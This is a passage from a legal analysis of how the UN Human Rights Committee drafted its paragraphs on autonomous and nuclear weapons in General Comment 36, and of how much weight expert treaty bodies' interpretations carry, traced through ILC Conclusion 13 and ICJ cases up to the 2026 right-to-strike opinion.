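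The paragraph lets a state use the weapons once the condition is met, so it is not a total ban. Some commenters on the draft had asked the Committee to say that states should not deploy fully autonomous weapons at all. Shany opposed this, arguing that machines lack compassion but also lack the fear and hatred that sometimes lead soldiers to commit war crimes, and that they can be more precise than older weapons. His 2024 article describes the paragraph as a call for a moratorium and says future systems might be compatible with human rights law once there is enough evidence about how they perform and adequate safeguards are in place. He had left the Committee by then and spoke only for himself, but the paragraph's wording supports his reading.

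Shany contrasts this with the 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war. The ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to apply force against people, as well as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It proposed these prohibitions as new law and did not claim that existing law already forbids every such weapon.

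### Did the "unless" clause come from states?

The Committee went through the draft twice and asked for comments in between. At the first reading, in July 2016, members could not agree on the sentence about new weapons and put it in square brackets to show that it was still open, as the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016) shows. Shany explained that the paragraph now also mentioned peacetime because, a week earlier, police in Dallas had used a robot to deliver the bomb that killed a man who had murdered five officers. (An operator controlled that robot remotely, so it was not autonomous.)

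The Committee finished the first reading in July 2017 and invited comments by 6 October. The passage, then paragraph 12, referred to "lethal autonomous robotics". An article on International Law Blog about the British comments describes the draft as concluding that states should neither develop these weapons nor put them into operation, and mentions no exception. If the draft really had none, governments would have turned a ban into a conditional rule.

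Judging by the Committee's minutes, however, the draft very probably contained a condition before states commented, and the comments changed what the condition was. On 3 April 2018, Shany reported at the second reading a complaint that the last sentence gave the impression that no normative framework already existed. This complaint makes sense only if the draft already mentioned a framework. Shany then proposed rewording the end of the sentence to make an exception for weapons used under "a normative framework that clearly provides" for compliance with Article 6 and other existing law. He described this as a change to the final part, and nobody at the meeting treated the exception as new.

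| Version | Weapons covered | What states are told | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of July 2017 | "Lethal autonomous robotics" | Should not develop or operate them (in brackets) | Very probably, that a normative framework exists |
| Shany's opening proposal, 3 April 2018 | "Fully autonomous weapons systems" | Should not operate them | A normative framework clearly provides that their use conforms with the law |
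| Ms Cleveland's proposal, same day | "Autonomous weapons systems" | Must not operate them | "Until it is established" that their use conforms |
| Adopted text | "Autonomous weapon systems" | Should not develop and operate them | "Unless it has been established" that their use conforms |

The earlier condition implied that the weapons had to wait for new rules, so a state that opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons could not easily have accepted it. The adopted condition requires only that the weapons comply with whatever rules there are. Mr Heyns, who had written a UN report on autonomous weapons in 2013 as special rapporteur on unlawful killings, welcomed Shany's rewording because it was neutral on whether the existing framework was adequate. He thought the paragraph had to take a middle way because some members might personally support a complete ban, but there was no consensus for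 one.

In the same debate, members dropped "fully" after Mr de Frouville argued that a weapon operating without any significant human intervention, and with incalculable consequences, would be incompatible with Article 6 in any event. Ms Cleveland worried that naming such weapons would suggest that they could one day comply with Article 6. Mr Politi objected to her "until" because it implied that a legal framework approving the weapons would soon exist, so Shany replaced it with "unless". Ms Cleveland also persuaded the Committee to refer to "relevant" rather than "existing" norms, so that the sentence would cover later law.

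The Committee adopted the redrafted paragraph later that month, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018). In the final document, the paragraph moved from the introduction to a section on how Article 6 relates to other bodies of law, directly after the paragraph on armed conflict.

### What governments objected to

According to the minutes of April 2018, some states regarded new weapons as a matter for the law of war and therefore not for the Committee. The chair, Mr Iwasawa, noted that a number of parties had recommended deleting the last sentence. The minutes do not name the governments that commented on autonomous weapons.

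The United Kingdom was one of them. According to International Law Blog, it "strongly urges" the Committee to delete the passage, arguing that it is unclear whether anyone will ever develop these weapons and that banning them pre-emptively would be pointless. The article notes that this objection concerns whether the weapons exist, not whether they are lawful. The objection is also weaker now. Shany cites anecdotal evidence that a Turkish-made drone with AI capabilities caused casualties when it attacked a militant convoy in Libya in 2020. The British could reply that this drone was not the kind of weapon they meant, which would be hard to disprove without an agreed definition.

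The American objections that most affect paragraph 65 concerned where the Covenant applies. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018), Shany reported that the United States had again opposed any application of the Covenant outside a party's own territory. The Committee nevertheless wrote that Article 6 protects people abroad when a state's military activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". On the American view, Article 6 does not cover a strike by an autonomous weapon in a foreign war, so the condition in paragraph 65 would apply only to uses at home, for instance by police. The United States could therefore reject most of what paragraph 65 is meant to do without challenging the paragraph itself.

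Several governments that accept that the Covenant applies abroad in some cases also thought the Committee had gone too far. France and Norway said its approach was broader than that of the European Court of Human Rights, and Austria and the Netherlands urged it to stay within that court's standards. These comments were about all uses of force, but a missile or drone that crosses a border is the most obvious case.

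The Committee refused to delete the sentence, but it added a condition that the governments seeking deletion could tolerate. Their tolerance fell well short of acceptance, because a government that thinks its existing weapons reviews are good enough can say it already complies with paragraph 65 without conceding that the Committee had any authority to write it.

### The firmer words on nuclear weapons

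The Committee used firmer language in paragraph 66, on weapons of mass destruction, where it was more confident of the law. It stated that the threat or use of these weapons, and of nuclear weapons in particular, is "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and can be an international crime. It also said, with no "unless" clause, that parties "must" take all necessary measures to stop proliferation, refrain from developing, testing, acquiring, stockpiling and using the weapons, and destroy their stockpiles.

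This was also a retreat from General Comment 14 (1984), in which the Committee had said that states should prohibit the production, testing, possession, deployment and use of nuclear weapons and recognise them as crimes against humanity. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3288th meeting* (2016) records the debate over whether to repeat this. Mr Bouzid and Mr de Frouville opposed any softening. Mr Salvioli, then chair, answered that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons allows the nuclear-weapon states it recognises to keep their arsenals, so the Committee could not simply call possession a crime against humanity. Shany added that the International Court of Justice, in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, had cited examples in which their use would not be unlawful.

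A week later the rapporteurs weakened the statement that the threat or use of such weapons "would in principle constitute a crime against international law" to "may amount to a crime". But they strengthened the wording on the right to life by agreeing to remove "prima facie" before "incompatible", because Mr Politi feared that the phrase would let a state argue that its weapons were compatible.

The Committee's confidence came mostly from existing treaties. Mr Iwasawa pointed out that nearly every state had ratified the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, so the Committee could take a firm stand against those. States also had a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith, which the Court had confirmed in 1996. The Committee had no specific treaty on autonomous weapons to build on.

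The nuclear-armed states did not change their policies in response. Eight of the nine are parties to the Covenant (China has signed but not ratified it), and none of the eight has given up its weapons or joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. They can also cite the Court in their defence. The Committee called any threat or use of nuclear weapons incompatible with the right to life, but the Court had been unable to decide whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The paragraph also requires states to act "in accordance with their international obligations", so a nuclear-weapon state can argue that its obligations under the non-proliferation treaty allow it to keep its arsenal while disarmament negotiations continue.

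Stronger language therefore did not lead to more compliance, but it did make disagreement easier to see. A state with nuclear weapons plainly does not comply with paragraph 66, while it is hard to find a state that admits to violating paragraph 65.

### Do weapons fall within the Committee's mandate?

Governments that wanted the Committee to stay away from weapons relied mainly on the law of war (international humanitarian law), which has detailed rules on whom soldiers may attack, by what means and how much harm to civilians is allowed. Under the principle of *lex specialis*, a specific rule takes priority over a general one. The United Kingdom argued on this basis that the law of war governs killing in armed conflict, and that it does not oblige a commander to consider non-lethal alternatives. If that is right, the Covenant's general ban on arbitrary killing adds little on the battlefield.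 States also negotiate limits on weapons in separate forums, where they bring military expertise and no limit binds a state that has not agreed to it.

Several governments made a similar objection to the paragraphs on war and aggression at the end of the draft. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018) shows that Canada did not think the Committee should deal with peace and security, and that the United States considered this a matter for the UN Security Council. The United Kingdom wrote that the paragraphs were "better suited to an aspirational document rather than a General Comment". The Committee kept the paragraphs but softened the claim that states which fail to settle disputes peacefully do not fully comply with the right to life, saying instead that they "might fall short" of complying with it.

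Some of the Committee's own members shared the doubts. Mr de Frouville said that the Committee had no experience of autonomous weapons and should be cautious while others were discussing them. He wanted to keep the statement that such weapons raise difficult questions and delete the conclusion. Mr Iwasawa thought that general comments should codify interpretations the Committee had already reached in its cases, not set new standards. Mr Ben Achour pointed out that the Committee was inconsistent, since it sometimes gave itself the right to lay down rules without any case law and sometimes refused because it was not a legislature.

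This objection is stronger than the one about *lex specialis*, because an interpretation developed through decided cases has already been tested against real facts and a government's response to them. The Committee had decided no cases on autonomous weapons, so its view rested on general principle and the comments it had received. Mr Heyns replied that the sentence set no new standard, since it only reaffirmed that any use of autonomous weapons must conform with international law. He described the adopted wording fairly, but he was also admitting that the sentence does not add much.

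The Committee had a strong answer on *lex specialis*. Article 4 of the Covenant does not allow a state to suspend the right to life, even in a public emergency. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right continues to apply in hostilities, although the law of war determines which killings are arbitrary. The Committee took a similar position in paragraph 64, where it wrote that the two bodies of law are "complementary, not mutually exclusive" and that lethal force consistent with the law of war is generally not arbitrary. Shany also relied on the Vienna Convention, which requires interpreters to consider other relevant international law that applies between the parties. An interpreter who follows that rule when reading Article 6 can hardly avoid mentioning the law of war.

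The drawback of this answer is that it leaves paragraph 65 with little content in wartime. If an attack that complies with the law of war is generally not arbitrary, then a weapon that can comply with the law of war will generally conform with Article 6. The Committee left open the possibility that Article 6 requires more. During the drafting, Shany said that a practice consistent with the law of war would not necessarily be consistent with human rights law. Paragraph 64 also says that states "should, in general, disclose the criteria" they use for lethal attacks and must investigate suspected violations. Mr Politi had warned that requiring disclosure only "where possible" would leave weapons controlled by artificial intelligence outside the rule, and the Committee dropped that phrase.

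Human rights law matters most outside armed conflict, where police may not kill someone merely because he belongs to an enemy force. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, says that force must then be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate, and that lethal force must be a last resort to protect life. It argues that a machine could not read the subtle signs in a person's behaviour that show whether force is needed, or talk to the person to calm things down. The law of war does not apply to ordinary policing, so the British argument for leaving the subject to that law fails for the part of the General Comment's sentence that covers "times of peace".

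It remains disputed whether the problem with autonomous weapons is that they make mistakes or that a machine decides to kill at all. If the problem is mistakes, better technology may solve it, and a conditional rule like paragraph 65 is the right kind. Shany takes this possibility seriously, and he compares machines with real soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry, rather than ideal ones. If the problem is the decision itself, greater accuracy cannot solve it. Shany sees a basis for this second view earlier in General Comment 36, where the Committee says that the right to life includes a life with dignity. He writes that, on this ground, one could claim that weapons delegating such decisions to machines are at first sight incompatible with Article 6. The Committee did not draw that conclusion.

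### The weapons talks up to November 2026

Governments preferred to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts for this purpose. Despite the name, the group's members represent their governments, so it is not an expert treaty body, and its agreements are agreements between states.

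In 2019, the year after General Comment 36, the group agreed on guiding principles that gave human rights law little prominence. The principle on human control, which Shany quotes, requires compliance with "applicable international law, in particular" the law of war. Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, complained that the principles gave priority to the law of war and disregarded human rights law. It also criticised the principle on accountability, which refers to developing and using weapons "in the framework of the CCW", the treaty's short name. Because that treaty is mainly concerned with hostilities, Article 36 wrote, the phrase further reduces the relevance of human rights law.

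The same complaint came up six years later, about the draft that negotiators had by November 2024, known as the rolling text. It began with a description of what counts as an autonomous weapon, which the Human Rights Committee had not attempted. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) found two major things missing: a clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its likely effects, and serious attention to systems that target people, including the danger of biased design and the legal problems under human rights law. These gaps overlap with the Committee's concerns in 2018.

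Paragraph 65 has had little visible effect on the texts that negotiators agreed. The people who use it or make similar arguments are mostly scholars and campaigners, including its own rapporteur. States have been more willing to mention human rights law in the UN General Assembly, where a resolution can pass by vote without consensus. The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, affirmed that international human rights law applies to them. This supports the Committee's claim that the weapons fall within its mandate, because a state that voted for the resolution cannot easily argue that only the law of war governs them. The resolution does not endorse the Committee's view that states should hold the weapons back until they have shown them to be lawful.

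In September 2026 the governmental experts reached a consensus text. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's Review Conference agreed on a two-year mandate for an instrument, but left open whether it would be a binding protocol or a political declaration.

The choice between a protocol and a political declaration also affects what paragraph 65 means. The Committee made the lawfulness of autonomous weapons depend on "other relevant norms of international law", and Ms Cleveland chose "relevant" so that the phrase would include later rules. If states adopt a protocol, the Committee can ask its parties whether their weapons comply with it, and the condition in paragraph 65 will have the specific content it has lacked since 2018. A political declaration would not be a norm of international law in the same sense. The Committee could still cite it as a sign of what governments think responsible, but states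 could reject the Committee's reading about as freely as before.

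## Does an expert reading count in treaty law when some parties reject it?

When an expert treaty body publishes a reading, some governments may endorse it and a few may object, while many do not reply. A reading that some parties reject can still help an interpreter, but it does not become the parties' agreed meaning. The International Law Commission takes this position in the last of its 13 *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), which address how the parties' later agreements and conduct affect a treaty's meaning.

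The conclusions do not bind states, but they explain how to use Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention, which the Commission regards as customary law for all states. The General Assembly's legal committee adopted a resolution on them without a vote in November 2018 (UN General Assembly, 2018).

### Conclusion 13, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 defines an expert treaty body as a body set up under a treaty, made up of experts serving in their personal capacity, that is not an organ of an international organisation. Besides human rights committees, this includes bodies such as the International Narcotics Control Board and the commission that examines states' claims to the outer continental shelf. It excludes the experts who monitor labour treaties for the International Labour Organization, because they are an organ of that organisation, although the International Law Commission accepted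 that the same reasoning might apply to such bodies. It also excludes bodies of government representatives, whose output is a form of state practice.

Under paragraph 2, the relevance of a "pronouncement", the Commission's general word for what these bodies produce, is subject to the rules of the treaty. An interpreter therefore has to look first at the powers the parties gave the experts. According to the Commission, the term a treaty uses for a pronouncement usually shows whether it is binding, since words such as "views" and "recommendations" do not normally describe binding decisions.

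An expert body's pronouncement cannot by itself be a subsequent agreement or subsequent practice under Article 31(3), because that provision covers what the parties themselves agree and do. In an August 2008 draft of General Comment 33, the Human Rights Committee suggested that its own body of decisions, or the parties' acquiescence in those decisions, might be subsequent practice establishing the parties' agreement. The United States and other governments criticised the idea, and the Committee left it out of the final text.

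A pronouncement may still "give rise to, or refer to" an agreement or practice of the parties. It gives rise to one when the experts state a reading and governments then adopt it. For example, the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights wrote in 2002 that the covenant it monitors implies a human right to water. In December 2015 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution that defined the right in the committee's language. The Commission wrote that this might reflect an agreement of the parties, if the consensus meant that all of them had accepted the committee's interpretation.

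The United States dissociated itself from the paragraph on water, partly because the definition came from the committee and a UN special rapporteur and not from an international agreement. But the United States has signed the covenant without ratifying it, so its objection does not by itself disprove an agreement among the parties. The example is also uncertain because a government may let a resolution pass without meaning to interpret a treaty.

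A pronouncement refers to an agreement or practice when the parties acted first and the experts report it. The experts' document is then only evidence of what the states did. Such evidence could be useful for a treaty with many parties, where nobody else may have collected it, but the Commission noted that human rights committees have rarely tried to identify the parties' practice on a particular provision.

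Under the second sentence of Conclusion 13, paragraph 3, a party's silence should not be presumed to mean that it accepts an expert body's reading. This applies the Commission's general rule in Conclusion 10 that silence can amount to acceptance of a practice "when the circumstances call for some reaction". The Commission reasoned that governments cannot usually be expected to take a position on every pronouncement, whether it is addressed to another state or to all states. The human rights committees alone produce many documents each year, and a small foreign ministry could not answer them all.

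The presumption is weaker when a committee addresses one state directly. The Commission wrote that some treaties may impose a duty to cooperate, which would require a state to consider and respond to a pronouncement about its own reservation or a complaint against it. A government can therefore ignore a general comment without conceding anything, but it may be failing in a duty if it ignores a finding against itself. Even then, its silence would not show that it agrees.

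Paragraph 4 is a saving clause. It provides that the conclusion is "without prejudice" to the contribution that expert pronouncements make to interpretation under the bodies' mandates. Paragraph 3 covers only the route through the parties' conduct, so paragraph 4 leaves open how much a reading counts on its own merits and under which rule. The Commission discussed several possibilities and did not choose between them:

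- Interpreters could use expert readings in the way they use supplementary means under Article 32, which they may consult but need not.
- Expert readings could help to determine the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose, which is the main task under Article 31.
- They could be a "subsidiary means for the determination of the rules of law", a category in the Court's Statute that covers judicial decisions and the writings of scholars.

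How an expert reading is classified matters most when it conflicts with what the text seems to mean. If it is a supplementary means of interpretation, it could hardly displace a clear text. If it helps to determine the ordinary meaning, it can influence interpreters before they decide that the text is clear.

### What governments wanted changed

The International Law Commission finished a first draft in 2016 and asked governments for comments. Its *Comments and observations received from Governments* (2018) contains a wide range of opinions on Conclusion 13. Belarus came closest to denying expert readings any value. It wrote that "only States parties apply and therefore interpret international treaties", and that treaty bodies generally write their documents for specific situations, which makes them unsuitable for interpreting a treaty. It also argued that referring to an expert document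 in a consensus resolution does not mean a government agrees with it.

The United States accepted that governments' reactions to an expert body could be subsequent practice, but thought this uncommon and hard to prove. It objected to the word "pronouncements" as carrying "an inappropriate implication of authority" and proposed "views" or "statements" instead. It also wanted a new paragraph stating that experts' views cannot by themselves be a subsequent agreement or practice. It asked the Commission to delete its examples of resolutions that refer to expert readings, because none showed that the parties had adopted the reading as their own.

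Germany pointed out that international and national courts already gave weight to expert pronouncements, but that the draft did not explain how these fitted into Articles 31 and 32. It wanted the Commission to address this and favoured treating them as practice under Article 32. The Czech Republic agreed that a pronouncement could be such practice, but wanted the Commission to delete the saving clause.

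The Nordic countries took a middle position in a joint comment that Sweden submitted. They wrote that expert readings are important but not binding, that they should not aim to amend a treaty, and that their weight depends on their "content, quality and legally persuasive character". This gives a government a reason to engage with a committee's arguments instead of just noting that its readings aren't binding.

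The Commission kept "pronouncements" and put the American point about subsequent practice in the commentary instead of the text. It kept examples of General Assembly resolutions, but advised caution before concluding that such a resolution implies agreement. It did not accept Germany's proposal, because a pronouncement is not practice of a party. It described pronouncements as "conduct mandated by the treaty" whose purpose is to contribute to the treaty's proper application. In the saving clause, it changed the contribution that a pronouncement "may otherwise make" to the contribution that pronouncements "make". The new wording implies that expert readings contribute to interpretation, which Belarus had denied.

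### A treaty with 100 parties

Suppose a treaty has 100 parties and its expert committee announces that a clause prohibits a practice. Sixty parties endorse the reading, 35 are silent and 5 object.

| Route | What an interpreter asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31(1): text, context and purpose | Do the words support the committee's reading? | Depends on the treaty; the number of endorsements is irrelevant |
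| Article 31(3)(a): subsequent agreement | Have the parties agreed on the meaning? | No, because 5 refuse |
| Article 31(3)(b): subsequent practice | Does the parties' conduct establish their agreement? | No, because 5 object, and nobody may presume that the 35 accept |
| Article 31(3)(c): other rules of international law | Does another rule that applies between the parties support the reading? | Only if such a rule exists |
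| Article 32: practice of some parties | Does it confirm the meaning, or settle an unclear one? | The 60 endorsements may help, but the 5 objections are practice too |
| The committee's reading itself | How good is it, and what is the committee's mandate? | It may carry weight, but the legal basis is unsettled |

Under Article 31, interpreters *shall* take account of practice that establishes the parties' agreement, but under Article 32 they *may* use practice that only some of the parties follow. An interpreter can therefore use the 60 endorsements as evidence or leave them aside. The five objections also count under Article 32. When several governments disagreed with the International Narcotics Control Board about supervised drug injection rooms, for instance, the Commission classed their disagreement as subsequent practice under that article.

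The number of parties endorsing a reading makes little difference under Article 31(3)(b). If 95 parties endorsed it and 5 objected, there would still be no agreement of the parties. If 60 endorsed it and 40 were silent, including five that had dropped their objections, the result would depend on whether the circumstances called for the silent parties to react, and the presumption is that they did not. The number matters more under Article 32, because the practice of 95 parties is better evidence of what a clause means than the practice of 60.

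The five objectors can thus prevent an authentic interpretation, but the clause does not get a separate meaning for them, because a clause ordinarily means the same thing for every party unless one has made a valid reservation. If a court concludes from the text and purpose that the committee was right, and uses the 60 endorsements to confirm its conclusion, that reading applies to the objectors too. The International Court of Justice reached its result this way in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), after finding that opposition from some parties prevented an agreement under Article 31(3)(b). If no court has jurisdiction, the disagreement continues.

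### The Wall opinion and the Covenant's reach

The Commission left it to courts to decide how much weight an expert reading carries in itself. The International Court of Justice faced a disputed reading in 2004, after the General Assembly asked for its opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. To assess the wall under the Covenant, the Court had to decide whether the Covenant applied there. Israel had told the Human Rights Committee that it did not. The United States read Article 2(1) in the same restrictive way.

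In *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT* (2004), the International Court of Justice accepted that the words could be read either way and relied mainly on the treaty's purpose. States sometimes exercise jurisdiction abroad, and it seemed natural to the Court that the Covenant should bind them when they do. The Court then found support in the Committee's "constant practice", including cases in which Uruguayan agents had seized people in Brazil and Argentina. The United States reads the negotiating history as supporting its own position, but the Court took it to show only that the drafters did not want people living abroad to claim rights from their home state that were the responsibility of the state where they lived.

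The Court recorded Israel's objection but did not treat it as a reason to discount the Committee's practice. It also did not explain why that practice deserved any weight. The International Law Commission later noted that court decisions often leave this unexplained. The opinion was advisory and did not end the dispute.

### Diallo and "great weight"

The Court gave its reasons six years later, in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo*, a case that Guinea brought against the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Diallo was a Guinean businessman whose companies claimed they were owed large sums in the country, then called Zaire. In October 1995 the prime minister signed a decree to expel him. The authorities held him for 66 days, released him, detained him again and put him on a flight to Abidjan in January 1996.

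Article 13 of the Covenant allows a state to expel a foreigner who is lawfully present only by a decision "reached in accordance with law". The International Court of Justice (2010) held that following national law is necessary but not sufficient. The national law must be compatible with the Covenant, and the expulsion must not be arbitrary. The Court based this reading on the terms of the provision and the purpose of human rights protection. It then wrote that the Human Rights Committee's decisions "fully corroborated" the reading, citing a Swedish expulsion case and the Committee's general comment on foreigners.

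It then stated the general approach. The Court is "in no way obliged" to follow the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant, but believes it should give that interpretation "great weight", because the Committee is an independent body that the parties established specifically to supervise the treaty. The Court gave three reasons for this approach:

- it makes international law clearer;
- it keeps international law consistent;
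- it gives legal security to the individuals who hold rights and to the states that owe obligations.

These reasons concern the legal system more than the Committee's expertise. If the Court and the Committee gave the same article different meanings, governments and individuals would not know which to follow. This argument applies even when a state dislikes the Committee's reading, since the uncertainty would be the same. Legal security is a weaker argument against a state that objected promptly and publicly, because that state never relied on the reading and other parties knew it disagreed.

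*Diallo* did not test the formula in this way. The Congolese government argued mainly about the facts and Congolese law, including whether the prime minister had the power to sign the decree. The Court accepted his signature but found that the decree violated Congolese law in other respects, among them the failure to consult the National Immigration Board. The Committee's reading agreed with the Court's, and the violation of national law alone would have put the expulsion in breach of Article 13.

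The Court has used committees' views to limit obligations as well as expand them. In a 2012 case between Belgium and Senegal, it cited the UN Committee against Torture when it held that a state's duty to prosecute covers only torture committed after the convention began to bind that state.

### Qatar v. United Arab Emirates

In June 2017, during a diplomatic crisis, the United Arab Emirates ordered Qataris to leave and restricted their entry. Qatar sued under the 1965 convention against racial discrimination (CERD), which prohibits distinctions based on "race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin". The Court had jurisdiction only if the dispute concerned CERD, so it had to decide whether "national origin" includes a person's current nationality.

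The convention's expert committee supported Qatar's reading. In a 2004 general recommendation, it had written that treating people differently because of citizenship is discrimination unless the treatment has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. It relied on this in August 2019 when it agreed to examine Qatar's parallel complaint about the same measures. Qatar asked the Court to give the committee's interpretation great weight. The Emirates replied that the committee had relied only on its own "constant practice" and had not applied the Vienna Convention's rules. The Court itself had used the phrase "constant practice" approvingly in the Wall opinion.

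In *Application of the CERD* (2021), the International Court of Justice began with the text, reasoning that "origin" refers to a bond a person has from birth, as do race, colour and descent, whereas nationality is a legal status that can change. It found support in Article 1(2), which excludes distinctions between citizens and non-citizens from the convention. The Court also reasoned that the convention aims to end hierarchies based on inherent characteristics, and noted that most parties' legislation differentiates by nationality.

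The Court also examined the negotiating history, though it thought this unnecessary. The United States and France had proposed a sentence stating that "national origin" does not mean nationality, but then withdrew it. Qatar argued that the withdrawal showed the drafters wanted to include nationality. The Court answered that the two states had withdrawn the sentence as part of a compromise that addressed the same concern in Articles 1(2) and 1(3).

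The Court turned to the committee only after reaching its own conclusion. It repeated both halves of the *Diallo* formula, wrote that it had "carefully considered" the committee's position, and added that the rules of interpretation had led it to a different result. It did not say where the committee had gone wrong, which is a weakness in the judgment because Qatar had a serious textual argument. Article 1(3) protects states' nationality laws only if these do not "discriminate against any particular nationality", which suggests that the drafters thought the convention covered some nationality discrimination. The Court mentioned that condition but did not explain what effect it has if nationality falls outside the definition.

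The Court rejected Qatar's case by eleven votes to six, but not all six dissenters supported the committee's reading. Judge Iwasawa, who had chaired the Human Rights Committee in 2018, agreed with the majority about "national origin" and dissented because he thought the claim of indirect discrimination needed a full hearing.

### The 2025 climate opinion

The Court can treat the parties' own decisions differently from those of experts, as its unanimous 2025 advisory opinion on climate change shows. It held that decisions of the parties' conferences can be subsequent agreements under Article 31(3)(a) if they express agreement on a treaty's meaning. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but the Court relied on later conference decisions to conclude that 1.5°C had become the parties' agreed primary goal.

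The Court used the committees' work as supporting authority on human rights. The Human Rights Committee had found no violation when New Zealand sent a man home to Kiribati despite his fears about rising seas, but it accepted that climate change could in principle make it unlawful to return someone to a place where their life would be at risk. The Court adopted the same principle. It also found that the effects of climate change can seriously impair human rights. The question here was mostly whether general human rights duties extend to a new danger, and nothing in the Covenant's wording ruled that out.

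### Why the Court followed some committees and not another

State objections do not explain why the Court followed one committee and not the other. Israel and the United States rejected the Human Rights Committee's reading of the Covenant's reach, and the Court adopted it anyway. The United Arab Emirates rejected the racial discrimination committee's reading, and the Court agreed with the Emirates. The Court did not treat a state's objection as a reason to give the committee less weight in either case.

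The clearest difference between the cases is whether the committee's reading agreed with the Court's own. In the Wall and Diallo cases, the Court formed a view from the text and purpose and then found that the Committee shared it. In the Qatar case, it thought that the text, context, purpose and negotiating history all weighed against the Committee's reading. Through 2025, the Court had not openly adopted a committee's reading in this line of cases that it would otherwise have rejected. A sceptic could conclude that "great weight" means only that the Court cites committees when it agrees with them, but this may be too harsh, because an expert reading can influence judges before they settle on their own, and a judgment would not necessarily show it.

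The committees' reasoning also differed. The Human Rights Committee had applied its readings to actual cases, such as those of people whom Uruguayan agents seized abroad. The passage the Court quoted from the racial discrimination committee set out when a distinction is justified, but did not explain why "national origin" includes citizenship. That was the point in dispute, so the Court had little reasoning to weigh.

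Agreeing with the committee would also have had larger consequences in the Qatar case. The Wall opinion was not binding, whereas accepting the racial discrimination committee's reading would have brought an unwilling state before the Court for a binding judgment. It would also have opened ordinary immigration laws in many countries to challenge as racial discrimination, although the committee would have allowed those that pursue a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The Court mentioned how common such laws are, but did not say that its decision depended on the consequences. Because there is only one clear refusal to follow a committee's reading, we cannot tell how much each factor mattered.

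## What did the International Court of Justice decide on the disputed right to strike?

On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that a 1948 labour treaty protects the right to strike. The treaty does not mention strikes, but a committee of experts had read the right into it over several decades. Most parties accepted that reading and some rejected it, so the case closely resembled the imagined treaty with 100 parties in the previous section. The objecting states showed that the parties had not agreed, but they still lost because the Court reached the same meaning on other grounds and used the experts' reading only to confirm it.

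### How the dispute reached the Court

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency with 187 member states. It gives employers and workers formal roles beside governments, so on its Governing Body, the executive, governments have 28 seats and employers and workers 14 each. Its treaty on trade unions is the Freedom of Association and Protection of the Right to Organise Convention, or Convention No. 87. According to Los Angeles Times' *United Nations’ top court says right to strike is protected* (2026), 158 countries have ratified it. Three of its provisions matter here:

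- Article 2 gives workers and employers the right to establish and join organisations of their own choosing.
- Article 3(1) lets those organisations draw up their rules, elect their representatives, organise their "administration and activities" and formulate their programmes.
- Article 10 defines an organisation as one "for furthering and defending the interests of workers or of employers".

Several ILO bodies monitor the Convention. The Governing Body appoints the 20 members of the Committee of Experts in their individual capacity to examine governments' reports. The Committee on Freedom of Association examines complaints about trade union rights and draws its 18 members equally from governments, employers and workers. When one state complains about another, the Governing Body can appoint a Commission of Inquiry. As ILO bodies, these fall outside the strict definition of an expert treaty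 body.

They arrived at a right to strike by degrees, as the International Court of Justice set out in its opinion.

| Year | Body | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Committee on Freedom of Association | The right to strike is an essential part of trade union rights (no reference to Convention No. 87) |
| 1959 | Committee of Experts | There is "a possibility" that a ban on strikes conflicts with the Convention |
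| 1971 | Commission of Inquiry on Greece | The Convention protects the right |
| 1973 | Committee of Experts | A general ban considerably restricts what unions can do under Articles 3 and 10 |
| 1992 | Committee of Experts | The right in Article 3 "includes recourse to strikes" |

Four more Commissions of Inquiry agreed with the one on Greece, the last on Myanmar in 2023. *The Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, a commentary on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, describes a "culture of recognition" that gradually grew inside the ILO after 1948.

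The employers' representatives stopped accepting this reading in 1989 and also disputed the Committee of Experts' authority to interpret the Convention at all. Each year the Committee on Standards, made up of government, employer and worker representatives, chooses cases to discuss from the experts' findings. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case that concerned strikes, employers and workers could not agree on a list, and the committee discussed no cases. In 2013 the employers asked the Committee of Experts to state in its reports that its views were neither legally authoritative nor binding. The Committee on Standards has left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87 since 2012.

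Third World Network, a non-governmental organisation based in Malaysia, summarises the ILO's account of the two positions. The employers objected to a universal and detailed right to strike and to new "jurisprudence" from a committee that, they said, had no power to make law. The workers argued that the supervisory bodies' consistent case law was subsequent practice establishing the parties' general agreement, much as the Human Rights Committee briefly argued in 2008 about its own decisions.

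The ILO, unlike the Human Rights Committee, could take its dispute to a court. Under Article 37(1) of the ILO Constitution, any question or dispute about the interpretation of an ILO convention "shall be referred for decision to the International Court of Justice". According to OnLabor's *From the Shop Floor to World Court*, the ILO had last asked judges in The Hague for such an interpretation in 1932, on whether a ban on night work for women covered supervisors and managers. The employers had themselves relied on Article 37(1) in 2013, when they argued that the experts could not interpret conventions because the Constitution gave that power to the Court.

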